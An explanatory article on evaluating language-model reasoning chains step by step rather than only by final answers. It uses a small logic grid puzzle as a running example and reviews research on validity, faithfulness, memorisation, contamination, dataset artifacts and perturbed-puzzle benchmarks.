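# Evaluating the intermediate reasoning of language models beyond final-answer accuracy

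## Reasoning chains, final answers and logic puzzles

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. When given a problem in arithmetic or logic, it usually writes out some working before it answers. This working is called a reasoning chain, or in some papers a "trace" or "chain of thought", and each sentence or numbered line in it is a step. Most tests of reasoning report only final-answer accuracy, the share of problems on which the model's last answer matches the known solution. Over the past few years, a number of researchers have started evaluating the steps themselves, because a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show where the mistake occurred.

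In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language that leads to the final output. They put a few problems with worked solutions before the new one and let the model copy the format. One test problem concerned a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After examples that showed only answers, the model answered 27. After examples that showed the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The steps helped only when they came before the answer. When the model wrote them afterwards, it did about as well as with no steps, and replacing them with a row of dots did not help either.

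Part of the explanation is that a model performs a fixed amount of computation in a single pass, so it cannot take extra steps within that pass when a problem is hard (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Reasoning*). The model gets around this limit by writing down a partial result, reading it back as input and continuing from there, for as many tokens as the problem needs.

A reasoning model is a language model that its developer has trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), to write long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 1,000 logic puzzles. o1 solved 81.0% and DeepSeek-R1 78.7%, compared with 36.2% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best ordinary model in the test. An early version of o1 wrote an average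 of about 5,350 tokens of reasoning per puzzle, while the ordinary model GPT-4o wrote about 540. Chains of that length contain false starts, checks and reversals, which make them much harder to grade than a two-line chain. OpenAI also showed users only a summary of o1's chains.

### Ana, Ben and Cal

In a logic grid puzzle, clues fix a one-to-one matching between several categories. The best-known specimen is the Zebra Puzzle, or Einstein's Riddle, with its row of houses. Here is a much smaller one. Ana, Ben and Cal each have one drink (tea, coffee or water) and one city (Oslo, Lima or Rome), and no two of them share either. The clues are:

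- Ana drinks tea.
- The person from Oslo drinks coffee.
- Ben is not from Oslo.
- Ana is not from Rome.

There are six ways to hand out the drinks and six ways to hand out the cities, so 36 possible tables. The clue about Ana's tea leaves 12 of them. The Oslo-coffee clue leaves 4, the clue about Ben leaves 2, and the last clue leaves 1. Nobody needs to list tables to find it, though. A careful chain goes like this:

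1. Ana drinks tea.
2. The person from Oslo drinks coffee, and Ana drinks tea, so Ana is not from Oslo.
3. Ben is not from Oslo either, so Cal is.
4. The person from Oslo drinks coffee, so Cal drinks coffee.
5. Ana has tea and Cal has coffee, so Ben drinks water.
6. Ana is not from Oslo or Rome, so she is from Lima.
7. That leaves Rome for Ben.

| Person | Drink | City |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | tea | Lima |
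| Ben | water | Rome |
| Cal | coffee | Oslo |

To score an answer like this, researchers usually ask the model for its table in a fixed format, and a program compares the table with the solution cell by cell. In *The Bicameral Model* (2026), for instance, the comparison ignores capitalization and differences in separators, and a puzzle counts as solved only when all cells match, a rule called exact match. To extract answers, Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire*, searched for the conclusion with text patterns and used a second language model for whatever the patterns missed.

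Under exact match, a model that swaps Ben's and Cal's drinks scores zero even though four of its six cells are right. Many studies therefore add cell-level accuracy, the share of individual cells that are right. On puzzles with two objects and three attributes, *MultiZebraLogic* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini got 36% of whole tables right but 70% of cells. Cell-level accuracy still gives no credit to a model that assigns each person the next person's drink and city, even though every drink is paired with the right city. *MultiZebraLogic* mentions this possibility and adds that it rarely happens. Cell-level accuracy can also be lower than whole-table accuracy, as it is for o1 on ZebraLogic (78.7% versus 81.0%), presumably because large puzzles contribute more cells and are also the ones o1 fails.

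By November 2026, the whole-table score on ZebraLogic had little room left to rise. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports 91.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini working alone and 97.9% for a small open model paired with a solver program. In the pair, the model only translates the clues and the solver makes the deductions, so even when the table is right, the model has written no deductions to grade.

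### Why puzzles suit the study of steps

A logic puzzle states all the rules needed to solve it. If a puzzle mentions Oslo, facts about the real city don't matter, so a wrong step cannot come from ignorance of geography, and a grader can check each step without looking anything up. In a medical question, a step may depend on a fact that the text doesn't state.

Test builders can also guarantee that each puzzle has only one solution. Lin and colleagues start from a random finished table, list every clue that is true of it, and then try deleting clues one at a time. After each deletion, a solver checks whether the original table is still the only solution, and if it isn't, they restore the clue. *The Bicameral Model* adds clues until only one table fits, then removes the unnecessary ones. Both methods produce new puzzles on demand, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them before.

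A solver can also check any claim about the table. To test whether "Cal is from Oslo" follows from the clues, it adds the claim's denial to the clues and looks for a table that fits. If there is none, the claim follows. Difficulty can be adjusted mechanically too. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M candidate tables, so a six-by-six puzzle has about 10^17. Lin and colleagues also measure difficulty by counting how often the solver Z3 reaches a contradiction and has to backtrack. Puzzles with no such conflicts can usually be solved by forward deduction alone.

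Lin and colleagues found that their ranking of models on puzzles roughly agreed with rankings in competition mathematics and programming. This is some evidence that findings from puzzles carry over to other tasks, but the rankings are based on final-answer scores, so they do not show whether a model that makes one kind of bad step on a puzzle makes the same kind in a proof.

### A right table from a bad step

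Now take a slightly shorter chain for the same puzzle.

1. Ana drinks tea.
2. Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is.
3. The person from Oslo drinks coffee, so Cal drinks coffee.
4. Ana has tea and Cal has coffee, so Ben drinks water.
5. Ana is not from Rome, and Cal has Oslo, so Ana is from Lima.
6. That leaves Rome for Ben.

The final table is correct and receives full marks under exact match. But "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is" does not follow, because the chain has not ruled out Ana. It omits the step that would have done so, which compares her tea with Oslo's coffee.

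Researchers use inconsistent terms to describe what is wrong with such a step. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the ways researchers grade chains and found no consensus on criteria. They propose four: factuality (the step agrees with the question and with reliable sources), validity (it has no logical errors), coherence (its preconditions are in place) and utility (it helps to reach the right answer). A step can fail several at once. On a puzzle, factuality mostly means using the clues as given, so a chain that misquotes the third clue as "Ben is from Oslo" fails this criterion. Truth and faithfulness also matter for puzzles.

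Truth is the easiest to check. A step is true when its conclusion agrees with the known solution, even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. All six lines above are true.

A step is valid when its conclusion follows from the reasons it gives and the results the chain has already established. Testing only whether the conclusion follows from the clues as a whole is too loose. In a puzzle with one solution, the clues together entail every true statement about the table, including "Cal is from Oslo", so a checker using that test would find every true line valid. "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is" fails the first test. If the first clue said that Ana drinks coffee, Ana would be the one from Oslo. Ben still would not be, so the stated reason would hold, but the conclusion would be false.

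In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models on puzzles by having them write each step both in English and as a logical formula. A solver then classifies the step. A step is valid if it is consistent with the puzzle's rules and clues taken together, but its negation is not. The other labels build on the same kind of test.

| Label in Ali and colleagues | Condition | Example |
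|---|---|---|
| Valid | The rules and clues together exclude the step's denial | Cal is from Oslo |
| Tautological | The rules alone exclude its denial | If Ana is from Lima, Ben is not |
| Novel | Valid, not tautological, not equivalent to a clue, and still open given the rules and the earlier accepted steps | Cal is from Oslo, before any step has placed him there |
| Contradictory | Cannot hold together with the rules, clues and earlier accepted steps | Ana drinks water |

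By these definitions, the unjustified line about Cal is both valid and novel. It would earn the reward for making progress, and so would "Ben is from Rome" as the opening sentence of a chain. This may not matter much for training, since the method raised puzzle accuracy on ZebraLogic by up to 15.43 points over the strongest baseline that rewarded only the outcome. But the definitions don't measure whether a model justifies what it writes. Some of the studies in Lee and Hockenmaier's survey are even more lenient and accept any step that does not contradict earlier ones, including the line about Cal.

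Lee and Hockenmaier call a step incoherent if it relies on something that has not yet appeared. Their example is "Next, we add 42 to 16" in a chain that never explained the 42. Suppose the puzzle chain had opened with "Neither Ana nor Ben is from Oslo, so Cal is". The inference is valid and both premises are true, but the one about Ana is not a clue and the model has not derived it. The distinction between incoherent and invalid steps is small here and depends partly on how charitably one reads them. A lenient reader could take "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is" as the same inference with the premise about Ana left unsaid. Lee and Hockenmaier note that human annotators disagree considerably about which steps a writer may leave out. Papers also define coherence differently. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) calls a step coherent if it follows logically from the steps before it,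 which is close to what others mean by valid.

In the strict sense, a step is useful, or has utility, if it belongs to a correct solution. In the Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 5, 7, 6 and 4, the move 5 + 7 = 12 is useful because 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 × 4 = 24 complete the solution. In a looser sense, a step is useful if continuing from it often leads to the right answer. A researcher can measure this without a worked solution by sampling many continuations and counting how many are correct. The unjustified line about Cal should score very well on this measure, since it is true and puts one of the three people in the right city.

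A logically valid step can fail to advance a proof, or even lead the model away from it. One problem in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) asks whether Alex is hot, and uses invented species so that background knowledge can't help. The model correctly derived that Alex is a dumpus. It then needed the rule that no dumpus is hot, but it used another true rule, that dumpuses are vumpuses, and validly concluded that Alex is a vumpus. It made an invalid step later in the same chain and never proved that Alex is not hot.

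Unlike the other properties, faithfulness cannot be judged from the text alone. A chain is faithful when it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. A model could have memorized the finished Ana-Ben-Cal table from its training data, printed it from memory, and added the careful seven-line chain. Every line would be true, valid and coherent, but the chain would be unfaithful. A model that really did overlook Ana, and wrote exactly that, has produced a faithful chain with an invalid step. Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by altering a step that ought to matter and checking whether the answer changes. Experiments of this kind have sometimes found only a weak link between the steps and the answer. Some authors, confusingly, use "unfaithful" for any chain whose bad steps arrive at a right answer. That is a mismatch between validity and usefulness, and it does not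 show what went on inside the model.

### Suppositions, dead ends and repairs

All of this works well enough for a reasoning chain that only moves forward, but Lin and colleagues point out that many of their puzzles require making an assumption, following its consequences, and retracting it.

In knights-and-knaves puzzles, every character is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which from their statements. In an example from Mondorf and Plank, Greeny says that Pinky is a knave, Bluey claims to be a knight, and Pinky says that Greeny is a knight and Bluey is a knave. If Pinky were telling the truth, Greeny would be a knight, so Greeny's statement would be true and Pinky would be a knave, which is a contradiction. Pinky must therefore be a knave, and it follows that the other two are knights.

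Proof by contradiction also works on the grid puzzle: "Suppose Ana is from Oslo. Then she drinks coffee. But she drinks tea. So she is not from Oslo." A grader who checks each sentence against the solution table will wrongly mark the first two as false. The first asserts nothing, and the second asserts only that Ana drinks coffee if she is from Oslo, which is true because it follows from a clue. Ali and colleagues' solver would label the bare formula "Ana is from Oslo" contradictory but accept the if-then version, so the verdict can depend on how the model writes the step. The model would make a real error if it entered coffee for Ana in the final table, because that conclusion depends on the supposition.

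An abandoned branch is a supposition that the model drops without refuting it, as in "Try Lima for Ben. Then Ana needs Oslo or Rome. Let's look at the drinks instead." Ben is in fact from Rome, but Lima was only a supposition, so there is no false step to record. By the strict standard, the attempt was not useful, because it forms no part of the solution. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* offers a fairer method, which scores each step using only the text before it. This keeps knowledge of the outcome from affecting the scores, which agree better with human judgments as a result. Judged this way, trying Lima for Ben was reasonable, because nothing had been deduced yet. The tokens it used are a matter of efficiency.

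If the model instead asserts "Ben is from Lima" and writes four lines later, "Wait, Ana has to be from Lima, so Ben is from Rome," the chain did make a false claim, and the later correction doesn't make that claim true. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that a single score per step doesn't show whether the model went on to correct an error. Recording only the earliest wrong step in a chain has the same limitation. An evaluation needs to record both that the step was wrong and whether anything in the final table still depends on it.

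A step can be valid even when its premise is false. Suppose a chain contains "Cal drinks water", which is false, and continues, "Ana has tea and Cal has water, so Ben drinks coffee. The person from Oslo drinks coffee, so Ben is from Oslo." Both conclusions are false, and the second contradicts a clue, but both inferences are valid if "what the chain has already established" is read as "what it has asserted so far". Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) built their classification around this case in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. For every step they identify its premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which a reader could verify it. A step with a fault of its own, such as a miscalculation or a bad inference, is a native error. A step that is sound in itself but has at least one incorrect premise is an accumulation error.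 Here the false line about Cal's water is a native error and the two lines about Ben are accumulation errors, so someone counting false steps would report three mistakes when the model made only one.

In the six-line chain with the gap, the line about Ana's tea is correct under this scheme, and "Ben is not from Oslo, so Cal is" is a native error. The lines about Cal's coffee, Ben's water, Ana's Lima and Ben's Rome all depend on that error, directly or through one other line, so they are accumulation errors. The chain therefore scores six out of six for truth but only one out of six under this classification. The first score is enough for someone who only wants to know where Ana lives, but the second is a better guide to whether to trust the same method on the next puzzle.

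### Memorisation, comprehension and reasoning

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can answer a test question correctly. One is memorisation, in which the model reproduces a sequence of tokens from its training data almost exactly. This tends to fail when the wording changes more than slightly. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof (the appeal to ignorance), which a person who had never met the term could not work out.

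They use "comprehension" to mean association between tokens, which survives paraphrase but involves no search through intermediate steps. For example, a model asked where Sammy should go to be where the people are can pick "populated areas" because the words are associated. The label is odd, since most people would want comprehension to mean more than that.

They define reasoning as a search for intermediate concepts that connect the question with the answer. Formally, the system starts from the input x and moves through states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on, until a stopping test H(x, sₖ) succeeds. This is a search because both the next move and the stopping point depend on what the system has found so far. A procedure that always takes exactly five steps does not qualify, even if its written output is long.

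In the Ana-Ben-Cal puzzle, the state is the partly filled table, the next move is to apply whichever clue has just become usable, and the search stops when all six cells are full. A model could also produce the table from memory if the puzzle was in its training data. Cal appears in none of the four clues, so a model could also match Cal with Oslo by association, without any deduction, if the person missing from the clues tended to get the most-mentioned city in its training puzzles.

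The question and the model's history therefore together determine which of the three the question tests. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may still have to search for a solution to the next problem, while the second may reach the same answer by completing a familiar pattern, somewhat as a pianist plays scales.

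## How shortcuts, dataset artifacts and memorised solutions produce right answers

A model that puts Cal in Oslo because the clues never mention him is using a shortcut, a rule of thumb that often gives the right answer without solving the problem. A model can also exploit a dataset artifact, an accidental pattern in a test set that reveals answers. If the program that generated the puzzles always paired the last person listed with the first city listed, a model could place Cal without reading the clues. Alternatively, the model may have memorised the table.

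These routes overlap, since a model needs some rule of thumb to exploit an artifact, but they fail under different conditions. An artifact is a fault in the test, so a better test removes it. A shortcut is a rule of thumb the model uses, and it may also work quite well outside the test. A memorised solution covers one problem and perhaps its close copies. A model that had memorised the old puzzles would fail on new ones from the same faulty generator, but a model that had learned the pattern of last person and first city would still get them right, and would do just as well with the clues deleted.

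Memorisation is sometimes easy to see when test questions have got into a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.5-Base answered one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and then wrote out the next one. The model reproduced the original's misspelling "examble", which it could not have worked out by reasoning about programming.

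Other evidence is less direct. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had to guess a hidden answer option in multiple-choice questions. All three guessed right much more often on existing tests than on newly written ones. They also had some success on the new questions, which they could not have memorised. The researchers suspect that the visible options sometimes form a pattern that reveals the missing one, such as 10, 20 and 40 when 30 is hidden, which would be a dataset artifact.

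### Early evidence from language inference

The best-known early studies concern natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build the large SNLI dataset, researchers showed paid crowd workers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against a baseline of about 35%.

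The classifier worked because the crowd workers had habits in how they wrote sentences for each label. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she is not taking money for them, and the neutral sentence was that she is selling them to help provide for her family. Across the dataset, negation was a sign of contradiction and an added purpose was a sign of neutral. The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Some habits may have come from the instructions, which used "animals" and "outdoors" in a sample entailment for two dogs in a field. Both words became strong signs of entailment. These habits don't make any single example wrong, but they skew how the examples are distributed.

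Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those the classifier got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"), and retested three strong systems. The best scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on artifacts. But a system that used only the classifier's cues would score close to zero on the hard questions, which were chosen because those cues fail, so the best system must often have compared the two sentences.

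Deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction in a model that sees only hypotheses. The paper's method gives less weight to artifact-heavy examples during training, and leaving it out lowered SNLI accuracy by only 0.20 points. The ordinary test score therefore barely reflects the change in training, presumably because the test set has the same artifacts as the training set.

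McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that natural language inference systems were following three shortcut rules. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, they tested this with sentence pairs written so that each rule would give the wrong answer.

| Suspected rule | Premise | Hypothesis the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made of the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
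| Accept any unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

Training data gave the systems little reason to avoid these rules. In MultiNLI, 2,158 training examples fitted the word-overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. The resulting test, HANS, has 30,000 pairs, and the rules give the right answer for half of them. Four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, then one of the best, were almost always correct on that half. On the other half they mostly scored under 10%. A system that merely found the sentences confusing would score about 50% by guessing, so one that scores under 10% is probably following a rule. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, the problem became less severe.

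### The argument from changed problems

Many studies of language models now apply similar reasoning to puzzles. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. A right answer can come from a procedure that ignores the structure of the problem.
2. Such a procedure fails when the structure changes.
3. Models fail on changed problems.
4. So accuracy on the original problems overstates how well models reason.

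The classifier that never saw a premise is enough to establish the opening claim. The next claim holds only for changes that make the shortcut or the remembered solution produce a wrong answer. A model that gives the last person the first city would still answer correctly if Ana were renamed "Dora", or if new clues still left Cal in Oslo.

Experiments can show whether models fail on such problems, but failure alone doesn't prove that a model recalled the original. A careful solver could also fail if the variant is harder than the original, is ambiguous, or looks like a misprint. Showing recall requires evidence that connects the failure to the original. For example, the wrong answer might be the original's right answer, or models might fail most on variants of problems they have demonstrably memorised. It also helps to know how people do on both versions.

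### Classic puzzles with a detail changed

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) contains 25 well-known riddles and logic puzzles and 149 handwritten variants, each with a number, a constraint or some other detail altered so that the answer changes. Many variants are easier than the originals. In one puzzle about measuring out four litres with jugs, a jug already contains four litres, so no pouring is necessary.

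Another variant concerns a condemned man who must choose between three deadly rooms. In the familiar riddle, one room holds lions that have not eaten for three years, so they are dead. The variant changes three years to three days, but models from all three companies tested (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) still chose the lions, explaining that they would be dead or too weak to hurt anyone. That explanation is false and very likely came from the original riddle.

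| Model | Variants solved (of 149) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 29.5% |

These scores lack a clear baseline. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe accuracy on the 25 originals as near-perfect but give no figure. They also write that models do significantly worse than humans on the variants, but the three people in the study graded the models' answers, and no scores are reported for people solving the variants. The benchmark therefore shows that these models failed many variants, but not how large the drop was or how hard a person would find the same questions.

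Some of the official answers are also open to dispute. In the riddle of the three rooms, the official choice is the room "full of fireplace of raging fires", on the grounds that the fire is in a fireplace. The models reasoned badly about the lions, but this answer isn't obviously better than theirs. In another classic puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random, and the chance that some of them collide is 3/4. In the variant, they "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is 0. One model stated that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction" and answered 3/4. It may have been recalling the original puzzle or sensibly correcting a garbled sentence. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote puzzles when a model found an unintended but valid answer, but the ambiguity in this one remained.

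Careless reading accounts for part of the failure. Telling five open models not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions, and to make a final check against the question, raised their accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 points. Reasoning models also did better than ordinary ones. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but missed 25 that the older model solved. The models in each pair also differ in ways other than whether they reason at length, so the gains may have other causes.

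A later experiment includes the comparisons missing here. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each with as few changes as possible. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the plain version, he rides out on Monday. Both versions end with the question of how this is possible. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times, and 100 people answered six questions each.

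| | Riddles | Plain versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 people | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the plain versions easier, so greater difficulty is unlikely to explain the models' drop in performance. Of the models' errors on plain versions, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues measured memorisation separately by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the higher its odds of solving it (an odds ratio of 1.43) and the lower its odds of solving the plain version (0.76).

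The plain versions arguably still read like trick questions. "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining, but leaving on Monday needs no explanation. Other questions, such as what "has keys and can open locks", have no single literal answer. Fascendini and colleagues found that some questions had valid answers they had not planned for, so they scored the responses both strictly and permissively, and the pattern held either way. People mostly took the same odd questions literally, but each person saw riddles and plain versions in the same sitting and could notice that some questions were ordinary. This gave them an advantage over the models, which saw each question on its own.

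None of the nine models had its extended reasoning mode switched on, so the results are weak evidence about models that write long chains of reasoning before answering. The drop also varied a lot between models. It was smallest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which averaged 91% over both kinds of question.

Comparing older and newer problems is another way to test for memorisation, because older problems have had more time to spread through training data. In *AlgoBench* (2026), GPT-4o solved 82.4% of programming problems from 2020 on the first attempt, but only 63.8% of those from 2024. When the problems were altered, its accuracy fell by 38.2 points on the 2020 set and 23.1 points on the 2024 set. By subtraction, it solved about 44% and 41% of the altered problems, a much smaller difference between the years than on the originals, as one would expect if it had memorised more of the older ones. The 23-point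 drop on the 2024 problems is still large, probably in part because the altered problems are harder.

### A score for memorisation

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a formula for memorisation and applied it to knights-and-knaves puzzles. They call it LiMem, the local inconsistency-based memorisation score:

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR)

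Acc is the share of puzzles the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those that it still solves after a small change to the puzzle. If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100 and still solves 36 of those 90 after the change, CR is 36/90 = 0.4 and LiMem is Acc × (1 − CR) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it still solved 81 of them, CR would be 0.9 and LiMem only 0.09. A model that solves 10 puzzles out of 100 cannot score above 0.10 however inconsistent it is, so a low score is a good sign only when accuracy is high.

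Ordinary unreliability can also produce a positive LiMem score. A model that has memorised nothing and has a 50% chance of solving any puzzle, changed or not, independently of the others, has an accuracy of 0.5, a consistency ratio of 0.5 and a LiMem of 0.25. With a success rate of p, the expected score is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25, so a score well above that needs some other explanation.

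Xie and colleagues found scores of that size after they fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o mini (trained them further) on up to 1,000 puzzles for each number of characters. A program then altered either the logic, by replacing all or part of a statement so that the solution changed, or the wording, such as the names or the order of the statements. On training puzzles with eight characters, LiMem reached about 0.5. Changing the logic generally reduced performance more than changing the wording. The models also failed more often on altered versions of puzzles they had solved when the originals came from the training set than when they were new, which makes it less likely that the altered puzzles were simply harder.

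The same fine-tuned models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of characters usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. Even Llama3-8B models trained entirely on wrong answers improved, perhaps because each wrong answer still had some of the characters right. GPT-4o mini did not improve when trained this way.

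Memorisation, as measured by LiMem, can rise together with generalisation because LiMem multiplies accuracy on the training puzzles by the share of solved puzzles that the model fails once they are changed. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, its LiMem rose while that share fell. In an invented example, if accuracy rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while the share falls from 0.7 to 0.5, LiMem rises from 0.28 to 0.45. The model has memorised more puzzles and has also become more consistent on the ones it solves. A high LiMem therefore means that accuracy on familiar puzzles is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones, but not that the model has learned nothing about how to solve them.

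Redefining knights as liars had a much greater effect than the other changes to the wording. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and LiMem for Llama3-8B was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as truthful because knights are usually good characters. If so, the models were relying on a shortcut tied to the word "knight", and it is misleading to call this memorisation of a puzzle.

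In TruthQuest, their own set of knights-and-knaves puzzles, Mondorf and Plank replaced "knights" and "knaves" with the invented words "jabbas" and "tettes", and this made no substantial difference. Their finding is compatible with the previous result, because renaming leaves the solution unchanged and an invented word doesn't suggest a wrong one, whereas redefining knights as liars makes the usual association point to the wrong answer. Most of Mondorf and Plank's models were also close to guessing. The best model, without worked examples, solved 29% of the simplest three-character puzzles, where guessing gets 13%. Models that solve so few puzzles have little accuracy to lose, so the renaming result is weak evidence against memorisation.

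### Shuffled clues and irrelevant sentences

Some experiments change a problem without changing its answer, so a correct solver could ignore the changes. For *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2025) collected 1,737 puzzles from practice papers for Indian government exams. They shuffled the clues in some, added one irrelevant sentence to others, and gave both kinds to the reasoning model Qwen QwQ 32B.

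| Puzzle type | Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seating arrangements | Clues shuffled | 17.66% | 13.97% |
| Family relations | Clues shuffled | 42.47% | 35.77% |
| Seating arrangements | Irrelevant sentence | 17.66% | 14.58% |
| Family relations | Irrelevant sentence | 42.47% | 45.21% |
| Codes and ciphers | Irrelevant sentence | 27.64% | 23.77% |

Shuffling lowered the model's accuracy by 3.7 and 6.7 points, while the irrelevant sentence once raised it. Halder and colleagues propose that the extra sentence may have disrupted a brittle heuristic, helping the model reason better. Chance is a simpler explanation. Family relations make up 8% of the benchmark, or about 140 puzzles, so the gain amounts to about four puzzles and the 6.7-point loss to nine or ten. The standard error of a 42% score on 140 puzzles is about four points. The model also sampled its answers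 with some randomness, so a few might have differed on a second run. Four of the five changes lowered accuracy, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that such changes hurt performance.

For a much larger experiment, reported in *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level economics exam questions and kept them unpublished. One version of each question included a red herring, an economically irrelevant passage that typically added 37 words to a question of about 226. Thirty-eight models attempted every version five times, giving more than 45,000 graded answers. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Every model did worse except Claude Sonnet 4, which improved by 0.2 points.

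Models could not have memorised these problems, and the passage did not change the correct answer, so memorisation does not explain the loss, but a shortcut might. Many of the problems depend on an early judgment, such as whether a constraint binds, and an irrelevant passage can push a model towards the wrong method before it calculates anything. People might make the same mistake, since exam questions usually contain only the information needed to solve them.

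Reasoning models were not detectably better at resisting the red herring. Those that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Only five models had no reasoning mode, so a modest advantage remains possible. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points overall but did not reduce the loss caused by the red herring.

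Akimitsu also had another model grade the written reasoning. Among answers to prompts that requested an explanation, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9% when the red herring was present. The share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning fell only from 85.9% to 84.6%, so checking only for this would have missed almost all of the harm.

### New puzzles and new structures

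Newer models fall for fewer traps of this kind, but they still fall for some. *BrainBench* (2026) groups commonsense questions by how they mislead. On questions that exploit a default assumption, GPT-4o mini got 7% and Claude Opus in thinking mode got 87%. On questions overloaded with red herrings, GPT-4o mini got 40% and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 93%. Questions with an unstated physical constraint were harder, and the best score was 73%, by Claude Opus 4.6.

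*The Token Games* (2026), in which models set puzzles for one another, provides stronger evidence against the recall explanation. GPT-5.4 solved 98.9% of the 455 puzzles it faced and GPT-5.5 solved 97.6% of 494, while GPT-4o solved 20.8% of 611. A model is unlikely to solve 98.9% of newly written puzzles by remembering their answers, but it could still be recognising familiar types of puzzle and applying a method it had learned for each.

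In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tried to separate that ability from reasoning about the particular case. They used puzzles such as Muddy Children, in which each child can see every forehead except their own. A father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks the children whether they know if they are muddy. If k children are muddy, those children first know in round k. Someone who remembers this rule can answer by counting, without working out what each child knows about the others.

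Gabay and colleagues gave some versions of the standard puzzles a new story, for example about gymnasts finding out who has reached a final. In others, each character could see only a random selection of the rest, so the counting rule no longer worked. Most of the models that could solve the standard puzzles also solved them with a new story, but all of them did much worse when the characters had only partial views.

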